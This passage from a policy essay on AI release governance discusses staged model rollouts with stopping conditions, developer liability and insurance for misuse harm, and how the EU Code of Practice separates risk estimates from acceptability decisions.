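A developer can limit the harm from a wrong estimate by releasing a model in stages. Suppose the first stage lasts three months and reaches a tenth of the attackers who would eventually get access. This stage would add about $3 million of harm if the original estimate is right. If the true harm is five times as high, it would add about $16 million, still far less than a full release would cause in a year.

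However, the stage would add only about 0.6 successful attacks to the five that happen every three months anyway. Even if the true harm were five times the estimate, it would add only about three. Seeing no rise in attacks during the first stage is therefore almost no evidence that the next one is safe, and a developer that expands access unless attacks rise will probably do so too soon.

The stopping conditions should use events visible on a small scale. Repeated tests against security software and the discovery of a vetted account linked to a ransomware group, two of the earlier triggers for revising the estimate, would both work. When a condition is met, access should automatically return to the previous stage, and someone who gains nothing from the release should decide when to continue. Otherwise the developer may treat the conditions as JPMorgan's office treated its limits.

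Withdrawing a model becomes more expensive as customers build products that rely on it, so their contracts should say when access may end. These measures don't work for a model whose weights are public, because the developer can't end access to it.

### Liability and insurance

While backstops restrict what a developer may do, liability changes its incentives by making it pay for the harm. If the developer in the running example had to cover all of the added $125 million a year, understating the figure would no longer make the release more profitable.

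In practice, the developer would pay much less, because victims usually can't tell whether the attack would have succeeded without AI or which AI model the criminals used. If victims could prove their case for only a tenth of the added harm, the developer would pay about $12.5 million.

Liability also works least well for the largest losses, because a developer can't pay more than it is worth. If a developer worth $2 billion is liable for a $5 billion attack, its owners lose at most $2 billion and have little reason to care about the other $3 billion. Sizova's model has the same ceiling. A regulator could require developers to hold money in reserve for such losses, as banks do. But if the reserve depended on the developer's own estimate, the developer would have another reason to keep that estimate low.

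An insurer would give an outside opinion and back it with its own money. If it charged $200 million a year to cover harm the developer estimates at $94 million, a reviewer should ask why, although part of the gap would be the insurer's costs and profit. Insurers also have weaknesses. They have no better data on rare disasters than anyone else, they may exclude such disasters from the policy, and they compete for customers. Insurance is most useful for harm that is common, traceable and small enough to pay for.

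Liability and insurance may not affect the individuals who approve a release. A developer could hold back part of their pay for several years and cancel it if the risk estimate proves far too low because they ignored evidence they had. If they lost the pay whenever the estimate was far too low, they might refuse useful releases to protect themselves.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to model each serious risk with state-of-the-art methods, starting from scenarios of how the harm could happen. They must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, but may do so in numbers, broad categories or words.

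The Code separates this estimate from the decision about whether a risk is acceptable. Companies normally make that decision using their own capability tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. A company can therefore estimate $125 million of harm and still base its decision on capability tests alone.

The company must also include a safety margin to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. The Code doesn't give a number for this margin, but a factor of 1.5 would be one way to apply it. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must not release the model until it has reduced the risk enough.

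Each company sets its own tiers and margin and justifies them in its safety framework, which it sends to the European Commission's AI Office. The office can question the justification, but neither the Code nor the AI Act contains a figure for acceptable harm. Two companies with identical models and the same estimate of $94 million could therefore reach opposite decisions if one used a margin of 1.05 and the other used 1.5, and both could argue that they had followed the Code.
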